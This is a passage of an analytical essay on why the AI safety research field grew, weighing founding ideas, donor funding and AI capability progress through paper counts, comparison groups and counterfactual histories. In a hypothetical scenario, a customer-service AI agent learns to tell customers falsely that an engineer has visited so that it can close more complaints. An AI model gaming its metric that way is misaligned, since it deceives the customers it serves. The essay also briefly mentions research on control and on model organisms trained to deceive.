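Of these, forums cost the least per person reached, and prizes can cost the most. The FTX fund's 2022 competition offered up to $1.5 million for a single entry. Money can buy persuasion as well as jobs, so it is wrong to credit ideas for everyone an argument convinced.

Ahmed and her colleagues did not set out to measure how many researchers came through each channel, and that is harder to establish. In a 2020 survey of about 2,000 people in effective altruism, roughly half said that 80,000 Hours, a donor-funded careers service, had been important in getting them involved. That figure is probably too high for the movement as a whole, because 80,000 Hours helped distribute the survey. Most people in the movement also do not work on AI.

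A simple model shows why persuasion and enablement need separate treatment. If *P* people are persuaded and able to do the work, and there are *J* paid places, then the number of researchers is

N = min(P, J)

Suppose 500 people are persuaded and there are 200 funded places. Persuading another 500 adds nobody to the field, while funding another 200 places doubles it. With 200 persuaded people and 500 places, the reverse is true. The more important cause can therefore change from year to year, and asking which mattered more "overall" averages over periods with different answers.

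The large number of applications to MATS suggests that places are now the tighter limit. More money would help only if there were also enough mentors, who take years to train. The model is also too simple because J and P can raise each other. Some people apply for a funded place before they are sure of the arguments and become convinced while they hold it, and persuaded people start organisations and raise money.

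The order of events helps show what convinced an individual researcher. Someone who was posting safety research unpaid before their first grant did not need the grant to be persuaded, though it may have let them continue. It is harder to judge someone whose interest first appears in a grant application. The best evidence would come from applicants whom donors narrowly rejected. If most of them did safety research anyway, the grants enabled less than they seemed to.

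### Who gets asked, and what they remember

Nearly all this testimony comes from people who joined the field. McLean, who interviewed 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024, acknowledges that all of them already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and that nobody from MIRI was available. Such a sample is fine for learning what people in the field believe, but it can't show how people who join differ from people who don't.

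Suppose that 4,000 of 10,000 AI researchers have read *Superintelligence*, and that 1% of readers and 1% of non-readers go into AI safety. A survey of the 100 entrants will find 40 who have read the book, and many of them may sincerely call it important. But the book had no effect, because readers were no more likely to join than non-readers. To show this, a survey would also have to include the 9,900 who didn't join, and hardly anyone surveys people about a field they never entered.

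People also remember arguments better than circumstances. Krueger is an exception, since he recorded the heartbreak, the failing music career and the lucky choice of course. Most accounts leave such things out, partly because people hear "what convinced you?" as a request for a reason. In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a more mundane explanation for the popularity of one branch of interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." To learn about such circumstances, an interviewer would have to ask who paid the researcher's rent in the first year, who else in the laboratory was already doing the work and which other jobs had fallen through.

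Training programmes probably already have better evidence in their old application forms. The forms are dated, they record what people wrote before joining, and they include applicants who never got in. Applicants tend to write what they think selectors want to hear, so the forms would overstate how much the arguments mattered. But that bias is probably similar from year to year, so it would not easily explain a jump in the number of people citing GPT-3 or ChatGPT.

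## Comparing cases in which the causes came apart

Comparing periods or groups can help show how many people would have joined AI safety without the same book, grant or chatbot, which people's own accounts of what persuaded them can't show. If two periods or groups are alike except that one had much more of some cause, that cause probably explains any difference in their growth. John Stuart Mill called this the method of difference in 1843. The history of AI safety as a whole has no such pair, but ideas, money and capability progress were sometimes strong in different years or different parts of the field.

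An analyst should write down what each explanation predicts before looking at the results, because almost any result can be made to fit afterwards. For example, someone who credits money can say that grants caused the growth that followed them, and that growth without new grants was a delayed effect of earlier ones. The results below are already public, so the predictions in this table are not real forecasts, but each explanation's prediction could still have turned out wrong.

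| Comparison | If ideas mattered most | If money mattered most | If capability progress mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2012 against later years | Growth soon after the arguments appear | Little growth until large grants arrive | Little growth until AI impresses people |
| Backed against other papers | Both grow as the arguments spread | Backed papers grow fastest | Other papers grow at least as fast |
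| Research areas | The oldest work keeps its place | The best-funded areas grow most | Areas that use current models grow most |
| Safety against fairness papers | Safety pulls ahead | Safety pulls ahead | The two rise together |

### Ideas almost alone, 2000 to 2012

Yudkowsky and Bostrom published many of the main arguments in these years. Money was scarce, and AI gave few people cause for alarm, although IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. If good arguments were enough to build a large field quickly, one should have formed then.

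AI safety grew little up to 2014. Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute followed in 2011. In 2014, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism, Bostrom's institute and MIRI still did almost all the work, and they spent $1.75 million between them. Two years later, more than 50 organisations had an explicit AI safety programme. That increase overstates the change, because many of the 50 were probably existing institutions, such as universities, that had just received a Future of Life Institute grant.

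It is tempting to conclude that the ideas had little power. But a field that starts with a few people can grow steadily for years and still be tiny. Suppose that three people worked on AI safety in 2000 and that word of mouth doubled their number every three years. After *t* years, the field would have

N = 3 × 2^(t/3)

people. That gives 48 in 2012, 484 in 2022 and 968 in 2025, and the headcounts for the last two years were about 400 and 1,100. The small size of the field in 2012 is therefore weak evidence that it needed a new cause.

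The way growth sped up is better evidence. The formula gives 76 people for 2014, which is almost certainly too many. In 2016 MIRI alone spent $1.75 million and had seven research fellows, so the same sum can hardly have supported 76 people two years earlier. The field's spending then doubled in both 2015 and 2016. Something after 2012 made the field grow faster.

Comparing the two periods can't show whether money or capability progress caused the growth, because both arrived within about three years. Much of the growth in 2015 was at MIRI, whose research agenda put little emphasis on deep learning, so its new staff were probably not joining to experiment on the latest systems. This counts slightly against the simplest version of the capability explanation, though MIRI's donors may still have been reacting to those systems.

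The ideas also changed, so the early period is a test of the ideas as they stood then. The arguments that Bostrom later gathered into one book were still scattered, few respected AI researchers endorsed them, and effective altruism had barely begun. A headcount also understates what the ideas achieved, because by 2011 they had persuaded Tallinn, who became one of the field's lasting donors.

Nanotechnology is a common example of ideas without a matching technology. In 1986 Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* described molecular machines that could copy themselves, and warned that runaway copies might consume the living world. The idea became famous, but nobody built the machines, and no large research field formed to prevent the disaster. Research on nanotechnology's risks did grow, but mostly on whether tiny particles in real products such as sunscreen are toxic. This fits the capability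 explanation well, but large donors never took up the issue of self-copying machines either, and Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist, argued publicly that they were impossible. Because money and expert endorsement were missing along with the technology, we can't tell from this case which of the three AI safety needed most.

### Backed and other papers

The three-conference study also identified each safety paper's backers by searching its first page and acknowledgments for names on a curated list of AI safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked that each match was an affiliation or a credit, not a passing mention. The study counts a paper as backed if it has at least one confirmed match.

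| | 2019 | 2026 (without NeurIPS) | Times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backed papers | 5 | 150 | 30 |
| Other papers | 4 | 804 | 201 |
| All safety papers with full text | 9 | 954 | 106 |

The share of papers with visible backing from AI safety's own donors and organisations fell from 56% in 2019 to 16%, and 800 of the 945 additional papers had no such backing. If those donors and organisations had paid for most of the growth, most of the additional papers should have had backing. The 2019 share is based on only nine papers, but the fall is probably real. If the true share had been 16% that year too, the chance of five or more of the nine having backing would have been less than one in a hundred.

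The count of backed papers is a lower bound, because the compilers checked only first-page affiliations and the beginning of the acknowledgments. They estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 share to about 17%. For the share to have stayed at 56%, there would have to be 530 backed papers, 380 more than the search found. An out-of-date list of organisations could cause a larger error, since new AI safety organisations keep appearing (at least two dozen in 2024) and the 10% estimate does not cover organisations missing from the list.

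AI companies also back safety research. Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers across all years, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Open Philanthropy is credited in 120, about one in twenty of the safety papers the compilers could read in full. The next most credited philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, has 10. But acknowledgments understate a donor's reach, because an author may thank an organisation such as MATS without naming its donors. MATS leads 48 of the papers, more than any other organisation.

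The falling share could mean that money mattered less over time, or that early money helped start a field that others then joined without needing grants. In that second case, donors could deserve credit for many papers that never mention them. For example, in 2024 DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of tools for examining the inside of a language model. A student in Seoul who used it would be building on the work of a listed organisation, but her paper would count among the others.

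Distinguishing these explanations would require tracing what the researchers behind the other papers had read and where they had trained. If early grants started the field's growth, these researchers should cite grant-backed papers heavily and should often have studied with former grant recipients. If capability progress brought them in, many should have started soon after ChatGPT's release with no such connection, often on problems that companies already wanted solved. The compilers suggest a citation study as future work.

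Comparing countries gives weak evidence about whether money caused the growth. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts "responsible AI" papers at six conferences, a category that covers privacy and fairness as well as safety. China's total rose from 322 in 2024 to 812 in 2025. American AI safety donors probably funded few of those papers, but the researchers who wrote them could easily have read work those donors paid for. The same figures show American output halving in one year, which looks more like a change in the data than in the research.

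The two groups of papers also differ in other ways. Conferences miss more of the work done at AI safety organisations, and some academics may have relabelled older projects. I think direct payment cannot explain most of the recent papers, but seeding probably explains a fair number, especially in interpretability.

### Research areas

Interpretability researchers look inside trained models, and alignment training teaches models to follow instructions and behave well, so both kinds of work need a trained model. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and decide, does not need one. MIRI had turned to it by 2013, before most of today's research areas existed.

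| Research area | Papers, 2019 to 2026 | Share of safety papers | Uses current models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% | Yes |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% | Yes |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% | Usually |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 286 | 12% | Yes |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% | No |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% | Yes |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% | Yes |

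On the face of it, this clearly favors capability progress as the cause. The area closest to the field's founding ideas has 27 papers, and interpretability has 24 times as many. These eight-year totals don't show how fast each area grew, but they mostly reflect the recent boom, because three-quarters of all the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026.

The bottom rows do not fit the pattern. Control is the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Model organisms are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, such as a habit of deceiving, so that researchers can study how the flaw works. Both areas depend on current models, yet each has fewer papers than agent foundations. Control was not short of money either, since Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research, which developed the approach, about $25 million from 2021 to 2023. Both areas are young, and much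 of their work appears outside conferences. The study also assigned each paper to a single area, so a paper on a model organism built to deceive may have been counted under "scheming and deception", which has 34 papers. Agent foundations may also be undercounted, since many of its researchers post their work online.

Grant funding doesn't match the ranking well. One tally of public grant records lists only about $1 million labelled for interpretability, the largest area, and about $97 million for evaluations, though the conferences have only 55 papers on evaluating dangerous capabilities. Nearly all of the evaluations money is from 2024 and 2025, and most of it came from governments. These figures understate the role of money, because many grants for general support or training also pay for interpretability, and companies employ some of its best-known researchers.

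The areas also differ in how useful they are to people who don't worry about catastrophe. Companies need alignment training for their products, and preprints on its main techniques rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. A compiler of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a catalogue of research on the safety of transformative AI, considered leaving out some well-regarded papers on robustness on the grounds that such work "still happens in a world where no research is motivated" by worry about catastrophe. Agent foundations has no similar demand from people without that worry. It also requires unusual mathematical skill, and in 2024 MIRI, the main organization working on it, moved from technical research to communications and policy. Any of these differences could have kept agent foundations small even if AI had improved more slowly.

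### Fairness research as a comparison group

Safety papers may have multiplied only because research on language models grew as a whole. To account for this, an analyst can compare AI safety's growth with that of a related subject whose researchers saw the same breakthroughs but had little contact with AI safety's donors or its arguments about catastrophe. If safety grew more, the extra growth needs a separate explanation. Economists call this method difference in differences.

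Research on AI fairness and ethics is the obvious group to compare with AI safety. The comparison works only if the causes specific to safety don't also affect that group. Roytburg and Miller provide some reassurance, since 83% of the collaborations in their network of authors were between people from the same camp. But the separation is incomplete, because about half the authors with more than one paper had used vocabulary from both camps.

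Stanford HAI uses keywords to count fairness papers and a broad class of "security and safety" papers at the same six conferences. The first row below shows the narrower count from the three-conference study.

| Papers | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, narrow definition | 48 | 101 | 370 | 744 | 15.5 times |
| Security and safety, by keyword | 285 | 276 | 521 | 641 | 2.2 times |
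| Fairness and bias, by keyword | 169 | 212 | 408 | 462 | 2.7 times |

Whether safety grew more than fairness depends on which safety count the analyst uses. The narrow count grew 5.7 times as much as fairness. The broad count grew slightly less than fairness. It had also grown less since 2019, when there were 162 papers on security and safety but only 57 on fairness, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Both keyword counts nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024, as we would expect if ChatGPT or something like it pushed up both.

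The broad class includes older work on making systems secure, which was well established by 2022. The surge was in research on the most advanced models and on misalignment. Early writers and donors cared about those subjects, but better models also gave researchers the most new material on them, so the extra growth fits all three explanations. Keyword counts may also miss new vocabulary, and some of Stanford HAI's figures change in odd ways. From 2023 to 2024, the responsible AI share more than doubled at ICML but fell by a third at NeurIPS.

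*Whose fairness?* (2026) sorted 692 fairness papers by hand. The yearly total rose from 53 in 2021 to 145 in 2023, then almost levelled off, reaching 156 in 2025. General work on fairness and work on language models accounted for the surge, while work on fairness in medical AI stayed steady. That contrast supports capability progress as the explanation, because medical researchers had much the same moral concerns as the others but less to do with the new chatbots. But if fairness research barely grew after 2023 while narrow safety research grew more than sevenfold, general excitement about language models can't be the whole reason for safety's growth.

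Fairness research is an imperfect control group, though, because it had its own arguments, funders and scandals. In 2018, for example, researchers found that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Capability progress also probably didn't affect the two fields equally. When a model learns to break into computers, safety researchers have a new problem to study, but the change creates very little new work for fairness researchers.

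### November 2022

The ideal test of how much money matters would be for a large donor to disappear while everything else stayed the same. FTX's collapse came close to this, but OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks later. FTX's fund had supplied over a quarter of the known grants that year, so if money drove the field's growth, growth should have slowed, whereas if AI progress drove it, growth should have sped up. The number of safety papers surged. The field could evidently lose that much of its grant funding and keep growing while AI was advancing so fast, but it might have grown even faster with the money. Other factors also make the result hard to interpret. Some of the 2023 papers came from work that donors had already paid for, the British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce that spring, and the scandal hurt effective altruism's reputation, which may have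 put off recruits. A more informative test would compare organisations that lost FTX grants with similar ones that had relied on other donors. ChatGPT's release affected both groups at the same time, so if the organisations that lost grants hired fewer people in 2023, the missing money would be the most likely reason.

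## Imagining the history with one cause removed

Comparing real cases has limits, because nobody can observe a 2015 in which Open Philanthropy did not exist. To learn more, an analyst has to imagine that history and argue about what would have happened. People who discuss AI safety make such counterfactual claims all the time, often in a single sentence. They say that without the grants there would be no field, or that companies would have done the work anyway. The historian E. H. Carr compared counterfactuals to parlour games, and their obvious weakness is that anyone can invent a past that supports what they already believe.

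Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, warns against such "counterfactuals of convenience". But he points out that calling something a cause usually implies that events would probably have gone differently without it, so historians can hardly avoid counterfactuals. He sets out rules, drawn from history and political science, for telling good counterfactuals from bad ones.

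### Rules for a usable counterfactual

An analyst should first specify exactly what changes. "If Archduke Franz Ferdinand had not been assassinated in 1914" could mean that the gunman missed, that he killed only the archduke's wife, or that nobody tried, and Austria-Hungary might have reacted differently to each. The analyst should also specify the outcome, since avoiding war that summer is different from avoiding it for years. Similarly, "without Open Philanthropy" could mean that the foundation never existed, that it ignored AI, or that it started on AI three years later. Adding detail helps only up to a point, because each further step makes the whole story less likely. Five steps that are each 80% likely have only a 33% chance of all happening.

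The change should also be small. A few hundred more votes in Florida would have made Al Gore president in 2001, with almost everything else about the country unchanged. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 would have required so many other changes that nobody could say which one had prevented the Cold War. Some of the best changes to imagine are choices that people nearly made.

The rest of the imagined history has to be compatible with the change. When the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have grown without railways, he assumed that engineers would have developed the car sooner. Jon Elster objected that people who knew enough to build cars would also have known enough to build railways.

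When imagining history without one cause, it is easy to forget that a substitute might have taken its place. Historians often cite a Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 as a cause of the United States' escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning another would soon have come along. People can also create a substitute by reacting to the change. Richard Ned Lebow argues that if the archduke had lived, Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany to adopt a defensive strategy by 1917, making a world war much less likely. Levy replies that German leaders would have foreseen this and had a strong reason to fight before it happened.

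An analyst should also say by what date the difference should show, since predictions about an imaginary past become less accurate the further they extend, just as forecasts do. Testing the story against a rival one then helps. Frank Harvey did this for the Iraq War by studying Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion and the failures of American intelligence. He concluded that Gore, as president, would probably have invaded too. Critics dispute this, but because Harvey set out his evidence, they can argue with each piece of it.

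For AI safety, the rules suggest starting with changes like these.

| Cause removed | A small change | Possible substitutes | When to look for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding thinkers | Bostrom never finishes *Superintelligence* | Russell and other scientists | End of 2016 |
| Large donors | Open Philanthropy chooses other causes in 2016 | Tallinn, Musk, universities, companies | 2019 |
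| Deep learning's advance | The network that won the 2012 image contest never enters | Other teams' networks | 2014 |

### Without the founding thinkers

Suppose Bostrom had fallen ill in 2013 and never finished his book. Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's earlier papers would still have been available. In spring 2014, before the book came out, Russell, Stephen Hawking and two other physicists published an article warning that people were not taking the dangers of AI seriously enough. The Future of Life Institute was getting started, so it could still have held its Puerto Rico conference, and Karnofsky was already leaning towards the cause. Open Philanthropy might well have made AI a priority anyway, perhaps a year or two later. The book would have been harder to replace among AI researchers, because the publicity around it forced many of them to discuss the subject at all.

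David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risks, has imagined a much larger change in his "quiet AGI timeline". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) In it, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, to DeepMind's Demis Hassabis or to OpenAI's Sam Altman. Hinton and Russell never worry, nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Deep learning still takes off, but companies take years longer to buy the chips and build large models. In 2021 cloud providers start selling a crude text generator with no more fuss than a new kind of storage. Their models don't match the computing used for GPT-3.5 until 2025 or the size of GPT-4 until 2026, each about three years later than in reality. Then spending surges, and by 2028 AI has mostly caught up with one of the fastest forecasts made in the real world.

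Engineers in this story still work on their systems' failures. One telecom company scores its customer-service agent on how many complaints it closes, and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited. Companies respond to such failures with dashboards and audit logs. A few laboratories fund research on making systems pursue the right objective, but only because misbehaviour costs money. Hardly anyone asks what will happen when the systems become much more capable than the people running them, until it is probably too late. Whether AI safety exists in this world depends on the definition. A broad count like ETO's would include plenty of articles, but almost none of them would be about preventing catastrophe.

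Manheim wrote the story to answer people who blame Yudkowsky and effective altruists for starting the race to build AI. He thinks these critics assume safety would have been a concern anyway. In his view, without the early thinkers, the world would have developed AI a little later and been far less prepared for it.

One reader replied that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom "or any direct replacement" would look much more like ours, at least by 2025. The reader expected that AI would be six months to a year behind, different people and companies would lead it, and there would be less alignment work. The reader pointed out that philosophy students already discussed thinking machines, that Deep Blue's chess victory was a major cultural event, and that writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were predicting when computers would overtake people, and concluded that plenty of technically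 minded people would have tried to build better chatbots and Go programs. The reader thought Yudkowsky's introductions between founders and funders sped things up, but that others were pursuing similar opportunities.

Manheim complained that replies like this treat technology as predetermined, but solar power was technically possible for decades while companies largely neglected it. He doubted that Microsoft and Facebook would have concentrated on language models if they had led the AI boom, and he thought a company's founders had a lasting effect on how seriously it took safety.

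Both stories break some of the rules. Manheim assumes that nobody takes AGI seriously, which does not follow from Yudkowsky's silence, and most of his conclusion depends on that assumption. Russell had written about the question in 1994, six years before Yudkowsky founded his institute. The rapid catch-up also depends on an unrelated event. In the story, ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to other companies during the pandemic, which later lets chip production grow much faster. The commenter assumes that nobody would have taken Yudkowsky's place. Removing everyone who might have done so is a far bigger change than removing Yudkowsky, and it leaves unexplained why nobody else was interested.

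### What evidence could choose between them

Manheim says his own story is not evidence. The two accounts are more alike than their tone suggests, since in both AI arrives later and alignment gets less attention. They differ on how much later and how much less, and evidence could help answer both questions.

To judge the delay, a historian could look for companies that were building large language models without influence from the founding thinkers. In January 2017, more than a year before OpenAI's first GPT model, Google researchers described a language model with up to 137 billion adjustable numbers, although only a small part of it ran for each word. Google researchers also invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, while working on translation. This work favours the commenter, because it suggests that at least one large company was already interested in scale.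 It doesn't show that Google would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on such models without a rival. Internal budget plans from before February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, would be better evidence, because later plans might be a reaction to OpenAI.

Earlier warnings can show whether someone else would have found the arguments if Yudkowsky hadn't. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really wanted. Good's paper followed in 1965. Both came before Yudkowsky's work, so the basic worry would very likely have come up again without him. This test doesn't work for warnings after about 2005, because most people likely to discover the arguments for themselves could have read them online first.

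But finding an argument is easier than starting a field around it. In 2008 and 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers, convened by their professional association, discussed the long-term dangers and was mostly sceptical about an intelligence explosion. If Yudkowsky and Bostrom had not been writing, researchers might have left the subject there until AI systems themselves became alarming. Hinton's change of mind in 2023 suggests that some alarm would have come anyway, because the new argument that persuaded him, about how digital systems share what they learn, came from his own research. But without Yudkowsky and Bostrom's writing, he would have had no safety researchers to join and few worked-out problems to point to.

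A comparison of AI companies can test Manheim's claim about founders. One rough count of citations to recent interpretability papers put Anthropic and Google DeepMind in front, OpenAI behind them, and every other AI company much further back. All of these companies would like to understand their products, so if commercial demand were enough to drive this research, the gaps should be smaller. But the leaders also do a lot of other research, and the others can read their published work instead of doing their own. Without Anthropic, these companies might have had to do more interpretability research themselves.

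The evidence fits the commenter's view better on when AI would have arrived, and Manheim's better on how much safety work would have been ready for it. These views are compatible because large companies had commercial reasons to build better models well before they had commercial reasons to worry about catastrophe.

### Without the large donors

Removing Open Philanthropy's AI funding from the history requires only a small change. In June 2014 Berger guessed that AI would receive less money than the foundation's other leading candidates, so the people involved had considered a future in which AI stayed a minor cause. Suppose the foundation had chosen that future in 2016 and given its AI money to biosecurity, while all other donors stayed as they were. The result depends on who else might have paid for each piece of work. Each entry in the last column below is a judgement.

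| Work that Open Philanthropy supported | Other possible support | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Tallinn and smaller donors, who had supported it for years | Survives but stays smaller |
| Russell's centre at Berkeley | His university salary, other donors, government research grants | Starts smaller or later |
| Georgetown's policy centre | Foundations interested in technology and national security | Opens some years later, or not at all |
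| Redwood Research | Tallinn, and the FTX fund for part of 2022 | Much smaller, if it starts |

Individual careers also varied in how much they depended on donors. Russell had a professorship, Amodei and Olah worked at Google in 2016, and Krueger began his master's degree before any large foundation took an interest in AI safety. None of them needed Open Philanthropy's money to get started. Someone who left a job in 2022 to spend a few months learning alignment research needed a stipend, and few funders outside AI safety would have paid one. So the people most dependent on donors were newcomers and those whose work didn't clearly fit in a university or company.

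Without Open Philanthropy's funding, few papers would have been lost directly, since only about one in twenty safety papers at the three conferences credits the organization. Its indirect effect through training was probably larger.

Almost any single grant could have been replaced, but the total could not, because the same few people are the possible substitutes in many rows of the table. Tallinn, for example, could not have paid for everything. In 2022 the known donors gave about $117 million, of which Open Philanthropy gave $73 million. Without that money, the others would have had to give 2.7 times as much as they did to reach the same total.

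Other donors would also have reacted. Tallinn presumably passed over some projects because he knew that Open Philanthropy would fund them, and he could have funded the best of these himself. Without a rich and friendly foundation, organisations would have had to look harder for new donors. But a large foundation's support reassures smaller donors, so some of them might have given less without it. Grant applications from those years would be useful evidence, because many funders ask applicants where else they have applied and what they will do if they are turned down.

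By 2019, this imagined field probably has MIRI, Bostrom's institute, Russell with fewer students, and safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. It has few training programmes and much less policy research. Imagining that no large donor took an interest would require a bigger change to the history. Tallinn and Musk reached their views separately from Open Philanthropy, so an analyst would have to explain why nobody like them came along.

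### Without deep learning's advance

In the smallest version of this change, Hinton's students would have missed the deadline for the 2012 image-recognition contest. Missing it would have made little difference. Other teams' neural networks had already won smaller image contests in 2011, and companies were using neural networks to improve speech recognition. Another team would probably have produced a similarly surprising result within a year or two.

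To keep AI from advancing at all, an analyst has to change much more. If computer chips had stopped improving in 2012, the whole economy would look different, and so would the fortunes of donors who made their money in technology. Deep learning thus illustrates the historian Paul Schroeder's complaint that a major counterfactual "will change too much, and a minor one too little" to explain what happened. Levy allows "miracle" counterfactuals, which don't have to explain how the change came about, but only for working out what a theory implies. For that purpose, we can suppose that in 2013 neural networks stopped getting better as they grew larger.

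If AI had stood still, the arguments about its risks would all have survived, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom had developed them without deep learning. Moskovitz would still have had his Facebook fortune and Tallinn his money from Skype, but both would have had less reason to give. By Karnofsky's account, AI risk would probably still have been a focus area without his belief that powerful AI might come within 20 years, but a less important one. Even that may be optimistic. He had waited for experts to take the danger seriously, and in 2014 Russell, the most important of them, gave faster progress as a reason for urgency, so without that progress Karnofsky might have kept waiting.

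Money alone could still have supported a modest field. At $200,000 a person, a hundred researchers cost $20 million a year, less than a third of what Open Philanthropy gave in 2022. Mathematicians, philosophers and policy researchers could have worked on how an ideal agent should reason or how governments might one day control AI. But they would have been hard to find, because few able people want to spend their careers on a machine that seems no closer than it did ten years ago. Interpretability and alignment training, which together make up nearly half of the safety papers at the three conferences, would have had no models worth studying. Companies would not have hired anyone to keep chatbots under control, because they would have had no chatbots.

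It therefore seems possible that AI safety would have had perhaps a hundred people by 2022 without deep learning, but not that it would have produced thousands of conference papers. Marginal Revolution claims that without progress there is "no real interest" in safety. That looks too strong if "interest" means any serious work, but about right if it means work on the present scale.

### How AI safety may have sped up AI

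It is hard to remove the thinkers or the donors from the history and leave everything else the same, because both helped to build the companies that advanced AI. The earliest example is Yudkowsky's introduction of DeepMind's founders to Thiel. Musk and Altman, who had both publicly recommended Bostrom's book, co-founded OpenAI in 2015, partly to keep Google from controlling powerful AI alone. Amodei, Olah and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 out of worries about safety, with early money from some of AI safety's donors. By 2023 Anthropic had become another competitor in the race, and Marginal Revolution noted that it was raising $5 billion and intended to outdo OpenAI.

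Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. That was 3% of the $1 billion OpenAI's backers had pledged, but nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million in donations that OpenAI later said its nonprofit had actually received. Karnofsky has explained that the money was partly a way to get a seat on OpenAI's board for a few years and influence its early decisions. He also guessed that without OpenAI, another company would have done similar things with less interest in the risks. It is hard to check that guess without saying which company would have done so and when.

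Effective altruists who went to work at OpenAI may have sped up AI more than the grant did. One participant in a discussion of the grant thought that the money had hardly any effect on the pace, but that these employees had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. Most of them did not join because of the grant, though it may have made the company seem more acceptable.

The most detailed argument concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, one of its developers, had led OpenAI's language model alignment team and was a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (Filan, 2021). The technique helped turn GPT-3's successors into ChatGPT, so research motivated by safety concerns contributed to the product that started a race between Google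 and Microsoft. In early 2023, Christiano wrote in the post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he still stood behind his work and was not persuaded by the arguments that it had done net harm.

A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. The critic argued that nobody else had been about to do the same, since ChatGPT came a year and a half after GPT-3 and almost no other laboratory had set up RLHF. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which slightly strengthens the argument.

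A defender of the work accepted the $10 billion figure but compared it with total AI investment, which the critic had put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. The defender calculated that the money increased investment by 2% to 5%, enough to bring AGI forward by a week or two, and thought AGI would come one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release. The critic answered that this money was aimed much more directly at AGI than most AI spending, perhaps making each dollar three to five times as important. The critic also saw a small chance of a far larger effect on the race.

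They also disagreed about substitutes for RLHF, on which there was some evidence. OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3 trained on examples of good answers and a later one trained with RLHF, and the defender had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. Others thought a free and convenient chat window was the main thing that won people over. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users in February 2023. One observer guessed that Microsoft had built it without RLHF. If that guess was right, the next best method was not good enough for a product.

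A defender also argued, in a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have built ChatGPT or something equally good, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. The critic replied that Schulman cared about safety too and might have held back if persuaded that the work would speed up AI. A substitute has to be independent of whatever the analyst has removed, so if the critic is right, Schulman is a poor substitute in a world without the founding thinkers, because his choices also depended on their ideas.

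Estimates of the total effect on AI's arrival vary enormously, partly because they remove different things.

| What is removed | Whose estimate | How much later AI comes |
|---|---|---|
| Founding thinkers and the companies they influenced | Manheim's story | About three years at GPT-4's scale, much less by 2028 |
| Yudkowsky, Bostrom and any replacement | Commenter on the story | Six months to a year by 2025 |
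| Influence of the LessWrong community | Participant in a 2023 discussion | About five years |
| Effective altruists working at OpenAI | Participant in a discussion of the grant | Six months to three years |
| ChatGPT's release | Defender of RLHF | One to four weeks |

None of these comes from a tested model. The best argument for a small effect is that computing kept getting cheaper. Chipmakers were improving graphics chips for video games whether or not anybody believed in AGI. If serious work on AGI had started ten years later, it would have started with much better hardware and caught up quickly. One forum participant reasoned that even a ten-year head start might therefore have brought AGI forward by less than four years. The argument is weaker if progress depended on a long series of discoveries that had to be made in order.

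This complicates the earlier removals, because in a world without the founding thinkers, fewer people hear the arguments and AI is also less impressive in any given year. If the field is smaller in that world in 2023, the difference comes partly from fewer people being persuaded and partly from the missing chatbot. An analyst who wants to measure the full effect of ideas should let AI fall behind, as Manheim does. One who wants to measure only the effect of persuasion should keep AI on its real course, and must then say who builds it without those thinkers. People who dispute whether Yudkowsky mattered often mix up these two questions.

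### Happening anyway and happening later

In the debate over RLHF, someone told Christiano's side that if others would have developed the technique anyway, his work could have done neither good nor harm. His side replied that "doing things sooner matters a lot", and that this is the main effect of work in most of science and engineering. Likewise, many of the causes of AI safety's growth made something happen sooner, but very few produced something that would otherwise never have existed.

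People who say that the field "would have happened anyway" should therefore say when it would have happened. They should also be wary of hindsight. Levy describes evidence that people who know an outcome rate it as more likely than they would have beforehand. In 2014 Berger, whose job was to compare causes like AI safety, did not expect it to get much of his own foundation's money, though a large AI safety field seems inevitable in 2026.

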